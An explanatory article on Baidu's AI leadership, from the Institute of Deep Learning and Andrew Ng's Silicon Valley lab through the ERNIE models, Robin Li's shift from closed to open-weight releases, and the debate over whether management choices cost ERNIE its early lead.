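# Baidu's AI leaders: Robin Li, Wang Haifeng and the ERNIE team

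## The people who built Baidu's AI work, from Andrew Ng to Wang Haifeng

Baidu runs China's best-known search engine. Robin Li (Li Yanhong in Chinese) co-founded the company and is still its chief executive. He and six colleagues held its first staff meeting in January 2000, in two rooms of a hotel at Peking University, according to 快科技's *崔珊珊卸任百度总经理* (2026). Search advertising funded the company's later work. In August 2016 Li told Baidu's annual conference that the age of the mobile internet was over and that AI came next, and he shifted the company's money and staff to AI. By Li's own count in 2021, Baidu had spent more than 100 billion yuan on research in ten years, according to 老编聊科技's *李彦宏，穿越“奥德赛时期* (2026). Its yearly revenue had only just passed that figure. The best-known result of this spending is ERNIE (Wenxin in Chinese), a family of AI models that Baidu first published in 2019.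 The early models handled text, and later ones also handle images, sound and video. Baidu launched ERNIE Bot, a chatbot built on these models, in March 2023.

Li, Baidu's co-founder, was still chief executive when the company announced its latest ERNIE models in November (Baidu, 2026). Under him, Sun Tianxiang heads the Foundation Model Department, which develops the main ERNIE models, and Jia Lei heads the Applied Model Department, which builds smaller ones for particular products. 财经网's *百度持续加码AI技术投入* (2026) reported Sun's arrival in July. Wang Haifeng led ERNIE until November 2025. As of August 2026, he was still chief technology officer and head of Baidu Research, according to *李彦宏坐镇，年轻人冲锋，老将离场* (王, 2026), an article on Baidu's reshuffles in the business outlet EqualOcean.

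### The Institute of Deep Learning

Baidu's interest in neural networks goes back to its failed bid for Geoffrey Hinton's company. In 2012 Hinton and two students, Ilya Sutskever and Alex Krizhevsky, won the ImageNet image-recognition contest with a deep neural network. Yu Kai, a computer-vision researcher at Baidu, wrote to Hinton at once. *Anthropic创始人，到底在“百度”经历了什么？* (成, 2026), a history for the technology outlet Leiphone that draws partly on insiders' memories, describes the bidding that followed. Li, Yu and the executive Wang Jin agreed that Baidu would pay 12 million dollars for the three men's new company, which Google, Microsoft and DeepMind also wanted. At 44 million dollars only Baidu and Google were left, and Hinton chose Google, explaining that back trouble ruled out regular travel to China.

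Baidu opened its Institute of Deep Learning in 2013, and Li took the title of director. Yu and Wang Haifeng built up the company's AI work. Wang ran the language and speech laboratories in Baidu's central technology division, while Yu oversaw vision and multimedia.

The arrangement lasted about a year. In 2014 Baidu moved Wang and his team into the search business, leaving the institute as something closer to an academic laboratory that mainly produced papers. So from early on Baidu had two AI groups, only one of which worked closely with the product and its data. 成 lists among the members of Wang's group Jia Lei, Wu Hua (who later co-wrote the first ERNIE paper), Wu Tian (the first head of the Foundation Model Department) and Yu Dianhai (now chief architect of Baidu's infrastructure for large models).

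### Andrew Ng and the Silicon Valley lab

Yu's last big act at Baidu was to recruit Andrew Ng, a Stanford professor who had been the founding lead of Google Brain, Google's deep-learning project. 成 writes that Yu made his pitch in a Starbucks in Mountain View in April 2014 and took more than half a year to persuade Ng. The date and the duration can't both be right, because Baidu (2014) announced Ng's appointment on 16 May. The error is small, but it is a reason to be cautious about the more colourful parts of that history.

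Ng became chief scientist and head of Baidu Research, which had two labs in Beijing, one for deep learning and one for large-scale data analysis, and a new lab in Sunnyvale, California. MIT Technology Review reported that Baidu planned to spend $300 million over five years on the Sunnyvale lab and a development office on the same floor, and that Ng aimed to hire 70 AI researchers.

Speech recognition was the lab's showpiece. Recognisers at the time combined separate parts (an acoustic model, a pronunciation model, a way of adapting to the speaker), and specialists had to rebuild and retune each part for each language. *Deep Speech 2* (Amodei, Anubhai et al., 2015) replaced most of these parts with a single neural network. Ng is a co-author, and the names are in alphabetical order, so Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, is listed first.

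The network takes in a spectrogram, a chart of the sound's energy at each pitch over time. Its first layers pick out local patterns, and recurrent layers then carry information forwards and backwards along the utterance. At every time step, the last layer assigns a probability to each letter or Chinese character, and to a "blank". The training method, connectionist temporal classification, adds up the probabilities of all the ways the correct text could line up with the audio and adjusts the network to raise that total, so nobody has to mark where one sound stops and the next starts. A separate language model helps choose among candidate transcripts at the end, so the system isn't quite one network from start to finish.

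Training used 11,940 hours of transcribed English and 9,400 hours of Mandarin. One model would have taken three to six weeks to train on a single graphics chip. The lab wrote its own software to spread the work over 8 or 16 chips, which cut the time to three to five days and let researchers try many more designs.

In the main result, on 100 short Mandarin utterances of the kind people speak into a search box, the system got 3.7% of characters wrong, while five people working together got 4.0% wrong. With so few utterances, that gap is probably only a handful of characters. The comparison with one person working alone is more convincing. Over 250 utterances, the system got 5.7% of characters wrong and the person got 9.7% wrong. In English, the system beat paid transcribers on three of four tests of people reading aloud, but it did much worse on speech recorded in real noise, getting 21.8%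 of words wrong against their 11.8%.

Amodei and colleagues also trained the same English model on different amounts of data. It got 29.2% of words wrong with 120 hours of speech, 13.8% with 1,200 hours, and 8.5% with 12,000 hours. They reported that the error rate fell by roughly 40% for every tenfold increase in data, and concluded that a speech system would keep improving as it was trained on more.

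Back in Beijing, Jia Lei's speech team in the search business had a working product and recordings from it. 成 describes an internal contest between the two groups, which Jia's team narrowly won. Ng then complained to senior management about the data Jia's side had used. The complaint is hearsay from inside the company, but it is certain that the speech team moved under Ng and that Jia left to co-found a robotics company. Baidu later hired him back. Deep Speech never replaced the older system on a large scale inside Baidu. The *Deep Speech 2* paper describes a version fast enough for live servers, but that doesn't mean Baidu deployed it widely. The Leiphone history also places Amodei on the team behind the first Deep Speech in 2014, but he is not among that paper's eleven authors.

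The lab's data experiments led to a more general study, *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues, 2017), which examined whether the steady fall in error was specific to speech. Narang and his co-author Gregory Diamos had worked on Deep Speech 2. Ng is not an author, and the paper came out nine months after he left.

Their method was simple and very expensive, at roughly 50 years of chip time. They took a strong existing model and its training set, shuffled the set, and cut it into pieces, each about twice the size of the one before. For each piece they searched for the model size that did best on a fixed set of examples held back from training. Then they plotted error against the amount of data. In translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech, the points fell close to a power law:

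error ≈ α × m^β

Here m is the number of training examples, α is a constant for the problem, and β is a negative number that sets how fast error falls as m grows. Theory had mostly predicted a β of −0.5 or −1. Nearly all the measured values were much closer to zero, which means that adding data reduced error more slowly than predicted.

| Task | Measured β | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
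| Image recognition (first guess) | −0.309 | about 9 times as much |
| Speech recognition | −0.299 | about 10 times |
| Translation (projected) | −0.128 | about 220 times |
| Predicting the next character | −0.094 | about 1,600 times |
| Predicting the next word | −0.066 | about 39,000 times |

The rows measure different kinds of error, so the table isn't a ranking of difficulty, but progress in language would clearly require the most data. The second finding was that better architectures moved the whole curve down without making it steeper, so a better design gave a one-off gain. Model size also grew more slowly than the data. For word prediction, ten times the text required a model about five times as large.

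Hestness and colleagues described limits at both ends of the curve. With too little data a model only guesses, and with enough data they expected error to reach a floor that more data couldn't lower, though none of their real tasks had reached it. Error in their largest runs also drifted above the line until they retuned the training settings. The work was useful because a team could measure small runs and estimate what a big one would achieve before paying for it. OpenAI later did this with computing power in place of data. More than five years after Baidu's researchers published the basic idea, the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) described fitting a power law plus a constant to much smaller runs, some with a ten-thousandth of the computing, and accurately predicting GPT-4's final loss.

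Ng resigned on 22 March 2017. *Baidu AI Leader Andrew Ng Resigns* (Crowe, 2017) reprints his farewell letter in full. In it, he called himself "the principal architect of Baidu's AI strategy" and said that his team had started two business units in two years, one for self-driving cars and one for DuerOS, a voice assistant. He praised Li as "the first large company CEO to clearly see the value of deep learning". The only reason he gave for leaving was that he wanted to work on AI's effects outside the big technology companies. According to the letter, Baidu's whole AI group had 1,300 staff, only 300 of them in Baidu Research. Crowe's own article wrongly puts all 1,300 in the Silicon Valley lab.

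成 gives a less cheerful picture of the last two years, including complaints about Ng's management. In 2015 Baidu apologised for breaking the ImageNet contest's rules on submissions, and Ng signed the finding that confirmed the dismissal of the researcher Wu Ren. Several academics thought the penalty far too harsh. None of this shows why Ng left. Baidu's shares fell nearly 3% within hours of the news of his departure, according to MIT Technology Review's *Baidu’s Plan for Artificial Intelligence without Andrew Ng* (2017). Other senior AI staff were leaving at about the same time, and a few months later Baidu merged the Silicon Valley lab into its self-driving unit and other departments.

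### Lu Qi's sixteen months

Wang Haifeng succeeded Ng as head of the AI group. Lee (2017) wrote on the day Ng resigned that Wang reported to Lu Qi rather than to Li. Lu, a former Microsoft executive with a background in AI, had joined that January as president and chief operating officer. Li put him in charge of products, technology, sales, marketing and operations, which made him the most powerful manager Baidu had hired from outside.

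Lu narrowed Baidu's focus. The company closed its medical unit within weeks of his arrival and sold its food-delivery business that summer. He concentrated on DuerOS and Apollo, a platform that offers self-driving software to carmakers. Both grew out of units that Ng credited to his own team in his letter, so Lu's contribution was to choose among Baidu's existing projects and open them to outside companies.

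In May 2018 Baidu announced that Lu would give up both posts. The stated reason was that personal and family circumstances kept him from working full-time in China. He stayed on as vice-chairman of the board. Baidu's shares fell by nearly a tenth that day, about three times as much as after Ng's resignation. Investors evidently considered the executive who decided where AI money went more important than the head of research.

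### Wang Haifeng and the first ERNIE models

Wang's background is in machine translation. He took his doctorate at the Harbin Institute of Technology and worked at Toshiba's research centre in Beijing before he joined Baidu in 2010. He ran language processing there and, at various times, search, the news feed and the mobile app. He was the first Chinese president of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the main scholarly society in his field. After Ng left, Wang merged the search team's AI work, Baidu Research and the Institute of Deep Learning into one group. By the end of 2018 he also ran Baidu's basic technology division, and in 2019 he became chief technology officer. 成 points out that as the AI group moved away from search, Wang's people lost the closeness to live products and data that had been their advantage over Ng's lab.

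Wang Haifeng's technical programme was to build knowledge into language models, an aim reflected in ERNIE's full name, Enhanced Representation through Knowledge Integration. *ERNIE* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2019), the paper that introduced the model, has ten authors. The Wang among them is Shuohuan Wang, not Wang Haifeng, who ran the organisation they worked in.

The paper starts from BERT, a language model that Google had published the year before. BERT learns by predicting randomly hidden words in a text from the words that remain. In Chinese, the hidden units were single characters, which Sun's team saw as a weakness. Many Chinese names and phrases are two to four characters long. If only one character is hidden, the model can guess it from the neighbouring characters without learning anything about the person or thing named.

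Take a sentence that Sun and colleagues used as a test, about the reform movement of 1898, which Kang Youwei and Liang Qichao led. Kang's name has three characters, 康有为. Hide the middle one and the model sees 康_为, which it can complete from habit. ERNIE's training went through three stages:

1. It hid 15% of single characters at random, much as BERT's did.
2. It hid whole phrases. Language software first marked where each phrase began and ended, and the model had to restore every character in it.
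3. It hid whole names of people, places, organisations and products. Now all of 康有为 is missing, and the only clues are the date, the reform and Liang Qichao.

To fill that last gap, the model must have learned a connection between Kang and the events of 1898. When the team gave both models the sentence with the name removed, ERNIE answered correctly. BERT produced 孙世昌, which looks like a Chinese name but isn't the reformer's. ERNIE got five of the six published examples right; in the sixth, it named Melbourne as the capital of Australia. Six chosen examples do little more than illustrate the difference. The proper comparison covered five standard Chinese tasks and used an ERNIE model the same size as BERT's smaller version.

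| Task (score on test set) | BERT | ERNIE |
|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? (accuracy) | 77.2 | 78.4 |
| Do two questions mean the same? (accuracy) | 87.0 | 87.4 |
| Finding names in text (F1) | 92.6 | 93.8 |
| Is a review positive or negative? (accuracy) | 94.3 | 95.4 |
| Picking the answer to a question (F1) | 80.8 | 82.7 |

F1 penalises both missed answers and false ones. The gains are consistent but modest, and Sun and colleagues credit them to the masking a little too readily. ERNIE also trained on text that BERT lacked, some 150 million sentences from Baidu's online encyclopedia, news service and discussion forum. It had an extra training task too, which was to judge whether an exchange from the forum was genuine or spliced together.

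Their experiment on the first task helps separate the causes. With a tenth of the data and only single characters hidden, the model scored 76.8. Hiding phrases as well raised the score to 77.3, and adding names raised it to 77.6. Using all the data brought it to 78.4. So the new masking added 0.8 of a point, and ten times as much text added another 0.8. The gain from more text is consistent with what Hestness and his colleagues had found.

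The first ERNIE model, in 2019, learned only where names and phrases begin and end, and was not trained on a database of facts. ERNIE 3.0, whose 2021 paper lists Wang Haifeng as an author, added facts by pairing sentences with entries from a knowledge graph, a store of facts in the form "Andersen, wrote, The Nightingale". During training, the model had to predict either a hidden relation in the entry, using the sentence, or hidden words in the sentence, using the entry. It had 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), compared with about a hundred million in the first ERNIE. It could also write text as well as analyse it, because one large shared network fed two smaller ones, one for each job. A chatbot needs to be able to write text, and Wang's team built one, ERNIE Bot, in 2023.

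Besides the models, Wang developed PaddlePaddle, the software Baidu's engineers use to build and train neural networks. Baidu released its code publicly in 2016. PaddlePaddle supplies ready-made network layers, calculates how each parameter should change after an error, and splits the work across many chips. Baidu could have used Google's TensorFlow or Facebook's PyTorch, which do the same job.

Wang argued for a separate Chinese framework on the grounds that model and software improve faster when one organisation develops both. A model too big for one chip needs software that can split it up, and the people writing that software need such a model to test it on. The Silicon Valley lab had already faced a smaller version of this problem. Its engineers rewrote the routine by which chips share their results, and that change alone made training two and a half times as fast. In a common framework,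 every later model benefits from a gain like that without anyone repeating the work. The models can also attract developers to the software. Sun's team published ERNIE's code and trained models in PaddlePaddle's public repository, so any developer who wanted to try the model had a reason to learn the software. Wang says PaddlePaddle and Qianfan, Baidu's cloud platform for models, now support more than a million business applications.

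## Robin Li's case for applications, and his move from closed to open models

Wang Haifeng's team built ERNIE, and Robin Li decided how Baidu would sell it and whether outsiders could download it. Since 2023 Li has argued that the value in AI lies in applications, the products that people and companies use. Until early 2025 he also argued that ERNIE should stay closed, so that outsiders could use it only through Baidu's service. Then DeepSeek, a Chinese start-up, had worldwide success with an open-weight model (companies usually say "open source"), whose trained parameters anyone could download, run and adapt. Within weeks Baidu promised to release ERNIE in the same way.

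### Applications first

"Constantly redeveloping foundational large models represents an enormous waste of social resources," Li told an industry event in Shenzhen in November 2023 (Confino, 2023, *Building AI models is an 'enormous waste of social resources'*). He compared a large model to an operating system, which is expensive to build but can run thousands of other products, and said developers need only a few of them. Fortune China's *李彦宏:不断重复开发大模型是极大浪费* (2023) reports him saying that the world needs millions of AI applications but not a hundred large models.

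China had more than 200 foundation models at the time, and Li said that hardly anyone used most of them, according to Chelsea Sun (2024, *Gap Between AI Development in China and that in the U.S*). He had an interest in saying so, because Baidu had launched ERNIE 4.0 a month earlier, and if China needed only a few foundation models, ERNIE would presumably be one of them.

At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2024, Li told developers to compete on applications and said that a foundation model without them was worthless. According to 周, 史 and colleagues (2024) in the newspaper Wenhui Daily, he also conceded that the rush to build models had helped China catch up, though it wasted a great deal of computing power. He gave the example of courier companies that used ERNIE to process orders and had cut the time to book a parcel from over three minutes to 19 seconds.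 He warned against the "super app trap", the belief that only an app with a billion daily users counts as a success.

The other half of his argument is about cost. Li divides the industry into chips, cloud computing, models and applications. Baidu works in all four, so its engineers can change one layer to suit another. For example, Baidu built one of its November 2026 models for its own search engine, which has to answer enormous numbers of people quickly. To save memory, the model compresses its record of earlier text while it writes, according to China Science Daily's *百度发布两款应用模型* (2026). Baidu's automated research system also spent about 168 hours adjusting how ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview runs on Baidu's own Kunlun P800 chip. This raised text generation to 6.2 times the baseline speed where quick responses mattered most, but total output on another test rose by only a third, according to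 Leiphone's *低调追赶的文心，一口气打出了快、省、开源三张牌* (2026).

These are Baidu's own figures, and they show that tuning across layers can be worthwhile, but not that Baidu's costs fall faster than those of companies that own fewer layers. 交银国际's *2024 百度 Create AI 大会纪要* (2024), a broker's note, reported that the cost of running ERNIE had fallen by 99% in about a year. That isn't decisive, because running costs were falling quickly across the industry, as Li acknowledged in Dubai in 2025.

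### The "intelligent organization" and the bubble

On 12 November 2026, Li told the Baidu World conference that the next phase of AI was the "intelligent organization". To explain why applications had not yet made most companies richer, he compared AI adoption to the early electrification of factories, when companies bought the new motor but left the factory as it was.

Li gave three rules for the redesign, summarised in TechNode's *Baidu’s Robin Li says AI’s next phase is the “intelligent organization”* (2026). A company should organise work by task instead of by job. It should write down what experienced staff know, so that colleagues and AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with tools) can reuse it. It should also measure the result of each workflow, so that the agents have something to improve against. As evidence, he cited Baidu, where the number of agents active each day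 had risen in a year from about 5,000 to 37,000, and the number of tasks they completed each week from 84,000 to more than a million.

Five days later, at the APEC CEO Summit in Shenzhen, Li set a harder test for AI, which was whether it increased companies' revenue or profit. He said spending on AI had yet to bring most companies significant gains in either, and that if this didn't change, the fear of a bubble "could well become a reality". AsiaOne published the Reuters report as *Baidu CEO says AI investment must deliver profits to avoid bubble* (2026). Baidu's agent figures don't meet this test because they measure activity rather than revenue or profit.

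Li's argument had also shifted. In 2023 he said too few people were building applications, but by 2026 he was saying that the applications existed and customers hadn't reorganised around them. He may be right, but the newer argument is harder to disprove, since he can blame any disappointing result on the customer's failure to reorganise.

Three years after Li called the duplication of AI models a waste, he found a way to earn money from it. Baidu opened a "Token Exchange", a market for access to other companies' models. (Tokens are the words and word fragments that models read and write, and sellers charge by the token.) Li told a conference that new models had come out almost every day in the first nine months of 2026, and that buyers couldn't tell which sellers to trust. The exchange therefore gives suppliers credit ratings and compares each model's "fingerprint" with that of the genuine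 model, to check that the seller is supplying what it advertises. Xinhua's *李彦宏首提“组织进化三原则”* (2026) reports that after a month the exchange had more than 100 sources of supply and handled 50 million calls a day. At the same conference, Li promised that Baidu would keep funding new frontier models of its own.

### The 2024 case for closed models

Li gave his reasons for keeping ERNIE closed in an internal speech in April 2024, and added to them in Shanghai in July and in a talk to staff that September. Baidu's managers had argued hard over the decision when they launched ERNIE Bot. They concluded that the market would have several open models anyway, so one more from Baidu would make little difference. *Robin Li does not open-source Wenxin Yiyan*, a news report that tidb狂热爱好者 copied to a software forum, includes this part of the April speech.

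His main premise was that "only by making money can we attract computational resources and talent," as TechNode (2024) quoted him. A company that sells access to its model can buy more chips and hire better researchers, and so build a better model to sell. Keeping its models closed allowed Baidu to charge for them but didn't guarantee that it could. In May, a month after the speech, Baidu stopped charging developers for three of its lighter ERNIE models. It cut the prices of its two flagships sharply in July, according to StatementDog's transcript of the earnings call, *百度 (BIDU) 2024 Q2 法說會逐字稿*. Baidu hadn't released the weights of any of these models when it made the cuts.

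Li also claimed that a closed model costs less to run than an open one of equal ability. He said that the strongest models were closed, and that the small models companies derive from them were also better. A company can make such a model by training it on a large model's answers or by removing parts of the large one. The small model keeps some of the quality at a fraction of the running cost. In a Shanghai speech reported in 新浪科技's *Li Yanhong* (2024), Li said that an open model needs more parameters to match a closed one, which makes it slower and more expensive. His argument depends on who has the best large model. If an open developer has it, that developer and anyone who downloads the model can shrink it just as well.

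In September he added an argument about machines, which Wallstreetcn's *Baidu CEO Robin Li's internal speech on the three major cognitive biases* (2024) gives at length. A graphics chip costs about the same whether it is busy or idle. Baidu's customers share the chips that run ERNIE, so those chips were busy over 90% of the time, while a company that runs its own copy of an open model may leave its chips idle for much of the day. Linux was free on a computer that the user had already paid for, but free weights come without the chips to run them. (The English text puts ERNIE's traffic at 6 billion calls a day. That must be a slip for 600 million, since Baidu reported only 1.65 billion three months later.)

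Li was right that running a model on its own server costs a small company more. But a cloud service saves money by sharing machines among customers, which doesn't require keeping the model's weights secret. Any cloud company can run an open model for thousands of customers at once.

Li's best argument was that outsiders don't improve an open model the way they improve open software. A programmer who finds a fault in Linux can read the code and send in a correction that every user gets. Someone who downloads a model gets billions of numbers that nobody can interpret individually, usually with no account of what data produced them. Meta encouraged people to contribute to Llama, its open model, but Li pointed out that Meta still did most of the work (Liu, 2024, *Open-Source AI Models Are Relatively Insignificant, Baidu's Li Says*). A company that retrains its copy also ends up with a separate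 model that misses every later upgrade to the original.

That is largely correct about how the weights develop, but the case against it rests on other benefits of open models. *人工智能时代的开源与闭源技术模式探讨*, a 2025 article in the bulletin of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, describes start-ups and universities adapting Llama and DeepSeek's models for legal documents, medical diagnosis and protein structures. It also cites a Linux Foundation report that flaws in open models get fixed much faster than flaws in closed systems. Adapting a model for hospitals doesn't improve the original, but it gives the developer a large group of people who know how to use its model.

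### The defenders of open release

That same April, Zhou Hongyi, who runs the Chinese security company 360, called the claim that open models are inferior "nonsense", in remarks that many people took as a reply to Li, according to Caixin's *China Debates Pros and Cons of Open-Source AI Models* (2024). An AI-written digest attached to that article describes a designer in Zhejiang who found closed models too expensive and too risky for his data, switched to an open model from Alibaba, and got the same accuracy.

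Fu Sheng, chief executive of the software company Cheetah Mobile, gave the fullest reply, at the Shanghai conference where Li spoke in July. He called paying for a closed model a "stupid tax", in the translation in TMTPost's *Cheetah Mobile CEO Calls Paid Closed Large Model as "Stupid Tax"*. Fu conceded that closed models might be slightly better, and that no open one had matched GPT-4 overall. But he said an open model was good enough for most of his customers' tasks, and spared them high fees and worries about data security. He also disputed Li's point about outside help, saying that many small users, like an army of ants, produce a mass of feedback.

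Li and Fu were each arguing for what they sold. Li had a closed model, and Fu built custom applications on whichever model was cheapest. They mainly disagreed about whether customers needed the best model or an adequate one, and Li's own belief in applications supports Fu's side. If the value is in what people build on a model, an adequate free model is a good deal.

Li's most quoted insult from this period may be a mistranslation. ChinaTechNews' *In Strategic Reversal, Baidu Open-Sources 280-Billion Parameter ERNIE 5.5 AI Model* (2026) reports that he repeatedly called open-source AI a "wealth trap". The phrase doesn't appear in the 2024 reports of his April, July and September speeches. It is probably a garbled version of 智商税, literally "IQ tax", Chinese slang for money people waste because they don't know better. That would fit Fu's "stupid tax", which sounds like the same insult turned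 back on closed models. Without Li's original Chinese sentence, "wealth trap" isn't safe to quote as his.

### From DeepSeek to ERNIE 5.5

DeepSeek's R1, a model that reasons step by step before it answers, became famous in January 2025. On 11 February Li told a summit in Dubai that "innovation can't be planned" and that Baidu had to keep investing even though AI was getting cheaper to run (Lim, 2025, *Baidu CEO defends heavy AI investments as competition heats up*). Two days later Baidu announced that ERNIE Bot would be free from 1 April. Baidu's Hong Kong shares closed more than 5.5% higher (Lim, 2025, *Baidu shares pop after it makes ERNIE Bot, its flagship AI product*).

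Analysts asked Li about the plan to open ERNIE 4.5 on the earnings call of 18 February. He said Baidu had learned from DeepSeek that opening its best models "can greatly help adoption", because people try an open model out of curiosity. He also said the decision reflected Baidu's confidence in its technology. Li Dan (2025) reports the exchange in *Baidu Says to Open-Source Best Model Ernie 4.5 is its Answer*.

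In March Baidu launched ERNIE 4.5 and a reasoning model, X1, and made the chatbot free ahead of schedule. By then it had also put R1, an open model from its rival DeepSeek, into its search engine, Fortune reported. Search was Baidu's most important product, and eight months earlier Li had said that open models didn't suit most commercial uses.

On 30 June Baidu released ten versions of ERNIE 4.5, with between 0.3 billion and 424 billion parameters. Their Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone use, change and sell them with few conditions. A version with 300 billion parameters beat DeepSeek's V3, which has 671 billion, on 22 of 28 benchmarks, according to The Decoder. Baidu published no comparison with R1 or the best American models. Li had warned staff the previous September that companies tune their models to the tests, so it is fair to discount Baidu's score too.

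On 5 November 2026, Baidu open-sourced ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base, the first model of a newer generation. It is a mixture-of-experts model. Nearly every layer contains 512 small sub-networks, and for each token the model picks ten of them, plus one that always runs. It therefore stores 280 billion parameters but uses only 14 billion at a time, so it needs about as much computation as a much smaller model. In 37 of its 43 layers, it compresses every 128 tokens of earlier text into one stored entry, while the other six can look up single tokens. 智东西's *280B总参数、14B激活！百度开源文心5.5 Flash Base，拿下同尺寸SOTA* (2026) explains the design and lists three open Chinese rivals of nearly the same size, including one from DeepSeek. Anyone who downloads Flash Base still needs enough memory for all 280 billion parameters, so Li's remark that free weights come without chips applies to his own model.

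"Base" means that Baidu released the model after its initial training on text, before teaching it to follow instructions. Flash Preview, an early version of the finished model, went on sale through Baidu's cloud a week later, and ifanr's *百度正式开源文心 5.5 Flash Preview* (2026) reported the release of its weights on 24 November.

| Model | Did Baidu release the weights? | Licence |
|---|---|---|
| ERNIE 4.5 (ten versions) | Yes, 30 June 2025 | Apache 2.0 |
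| ERNIE X1 | Not with ERNIE 4.5 | None found |
| ERNIE 5.0 and 5.1 | Apparently not | None found |
| ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base | Yes, 5 November 2026 | Apparently Baidu's own |
| ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview | Yes, 24 November 2026 | Apache 2.0 |

The entry for ERNIE 5.0 and 5.1 rests on an absence of evidence. Baidu's model page lists both without making clear whether they are open, and ChinaTechNews's account of the open releases goes straight from 4.5 to 5.5. The licence for Flash Base is also uncertain, because the only source for Baidu having written its own terms is a software directory, TrustList's *ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base* (2026). If both entries are right, Baidu is well short of a full move to open models, having opened one generation, closed the next, and then opened the fast, cheap line of the one after that.

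### What Li gave up

Li has clearly abandoned the belief that one more open model from Baidu would make little difference. DeepSeek had shown how many people an open release could reach, and Li told investors that he had learned from it. He also no longer acts as if only closed models could earn money. At busy times, Baidu charges 2 yuan per million input tokens and 8 yuan per million output tokens for Flash Preview, before discounts, while giving the same model away. A few weeks of sales can't show whether this business is profitable.

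His claim that the strongest models are closed has held up better. ifanr reported that Flash Preview ranked second among open models and fourth among Chinese ones on CodeArena WebDev, a ranking of models that build web pages, so at least two of the three Chinese models above it must be closed. Li also doesn't seem to have conceded that outsiders improve an open model. He opened ERNIE 4.5 to get more people to use it, which is compatible with everything he said about Llama.

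The change also fits Li's oldest argument. In his 2023 Shenzhen speech, he called repeated training a waste, and the simplest way to avoid it is to let others use your model. In *ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base* (2026), Baidu hopes the release "spares more developers the cost of large-scale pre-training". Li could have drawn that conclusion in 2023, but he did so only after DeepSeek had taken the attention of the developers Baidu wanted. Competition explains the timing far better than a change of principle does. New staff don't explain it either. Sun Tianxiang, head of the Foundation Model Department, had earlier led work on MOSS, one of China's first open chatbot models, but he joined Baidu more than a year after the ERNIE 4.5 release.

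## Did leadership decisions cost ERNIE its early lead?

Baidu launched ERNIE Bot in March 2023, before any other big Chinese company had a comparable chatbot, and for a while ERNIE led the domestic field. By June 2026 the standalone ERNIE app wasn't among China's ten most-used AI apps. Critics blame Baidu's managers. Defenders say the app is the wrong measure, and others mostly blame American chip rules, a shrinking search business and richer rivals.

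### Three explanations

Critics say Baidu had the model and the audience first, then confused people about what it was selling. It launched the chatbot as Wenxin Yiyan, renamed it Wenxiaoyan in 2024 and now calls it Wenxin, which is also the name of the whole model family. Until early 2025 it charged for the best version and kept the models closed, so fewer people tried them. It also built overlapping products. ChinaTechNews' *Baidu Highlights Massive AI Growth in Latest Financial Report* (2026) lists two office assistants, Baidu Dazi with 6.74 million monthly users and Kuku AI with more than 25 million.

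Baidu has also changed managers often, which makes it hard to keep a product on course. EqualOcean counts four heads of the search and app business since 2019, and at least 14 departures at vice-president level in about two years from 2023. Zhao Shiqi, whom Li had personally supervised as a postdoctoral researcher, returned from Huawei to run search in January 2024 and left again in March 2026. Chen Yingmei, a young product manager, played a central part in the biggest redesign of Baidu's search in ten years and left before the end of the same year. Baidu's total workforce also fell, from 41,300 in 2022 to 35,900 at the end of 2025.

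Xiao Xi makes the case for Baidu's course in an article from the business site 36Kr, which KrASIA translated in February 2026. Xiao argues that people shouldn't have to go looking for AI. The Baidu app already had more than 700 million monthly users, so Baidu added an ERNIE button that let them switch from search with one tap. Google did much the same when it built Gemini into Gmail and Android. Baidu's rivals, meanwhile, were spending what industry observers estimated at 6 billion yuan to attract users, including 1 billion that Tencent gave away in cash gifts. On this view, ERNIE's standalone app is tiny because Baidu made a sensible choice. Defenders can also point to ERNIE 5.5, which came out within a year of the reorganisation, as a sign that the new structure works.

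People who stress causes outside the control of Baidu's managers start with chips. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China. Baidu has its own Kunlun chips but can't supply enough of them. Longbridge Securities, a broker, estimated that Baidu's chip unit shipped about 60,000 of its P800 chips in 2025 against orders for more than 200,000, because Samsung lacked the capacity to produce the rest. Baidu's advertising revenue, which paid for ERNIE, is also shrinking. Competition has grown too. By July 2026 ByteDance's model business had annual recurring revenue of $4 billion, more than the other main Chinese model companies combined, according to press reports that EqualOcean cites.

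American chip controls explain why Chinese models trail American ones much better than they explain why ERNIE fell behind other Chinese models. ByteDance, Alibaba and DeepSeek face the same controls, and Baidu should have had some protection because it designs its own chips. The controls may still have hurt Baidu more than its rivals, for instance if its Kunlun chips were harder to train on, but showing that would require details of Baidu's training runs.

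### Five million users or 360 million

In June 2026 the standalone ERNIE app had fewer than 5 million monthly users, while ByteDance's Doubao had 382 million. ERNIE Assistant, the version inside Baidu's search app, had 360 million in the first quarter. Neither the more than 75-fold gap between Doubao and the standalone app nor the small gap between Doubao and ERNIE Assistant accurately measures how far Baidu fell behind.

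The Doubao figure comes from QuestMobile, a research firm that ranks standalone AI apps. It counts people who install an app and open it at least once in the month. The app in tenth place had 6.2 million users, which fits with ERNIE's absence from the list. The ranking leaves out AI features inside other apps, whether Baidu's or ByteDance's.

ERNIE Assistant's total counts people who used it at least once in a month inside an app they already had, usually for searching. Someone who used it once counts the same as someone who uses it all day. Doubao's total counts users the same way, but they had to install the app first. The two figures also cover different months.

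KrASIA cites a Wall Street Journal report from January 2026 that put ERNIE Bot at over 200 million monthly users. That number is only plausible if it refers to the assistant in Baidu's search app, which would mean the assistant grew by more than half in a few months. Few products that people have to seek out grow that fast, but a company that can put a button in front of 700 million people quite possibly could. The 360 million figure is therefore good evidence that Baidu can reach people but weak evidence that they prefer ERNIE. A daily figure for ERNIE Assistant would be a better test, and could be compared with Doubao's, which had passed 100 million users by the end of 2025.

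Xiao's argument has also weakened in one respect. It depends on the size of the Baidu app's audience, which Baidu can no longer take for granted. The app's monthly users fell from 708 million in September 2025 to 604 million a year later, according to 中国商报's *百度核心AI新业务收入占比连续3个季度过半* (2026). This doesn't prove that putting ERNIE in search was a mistake, because the app might have lost even more users without AI.

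### Who should direct the models

Baidu took ERNIE away from Wang Haifeng on 25 November 2025, when it created two model departments that reported directly to Li. Wu Tian headed the Foundation Model Department and Jia Lei the Applied Model Department. Wang kept his other posts, including chair of the Technical Strategy Committee (Pandaily, *Baidu Establishes Two New Large Model R&D Departments Reporting Directly to CEO*, 2025).

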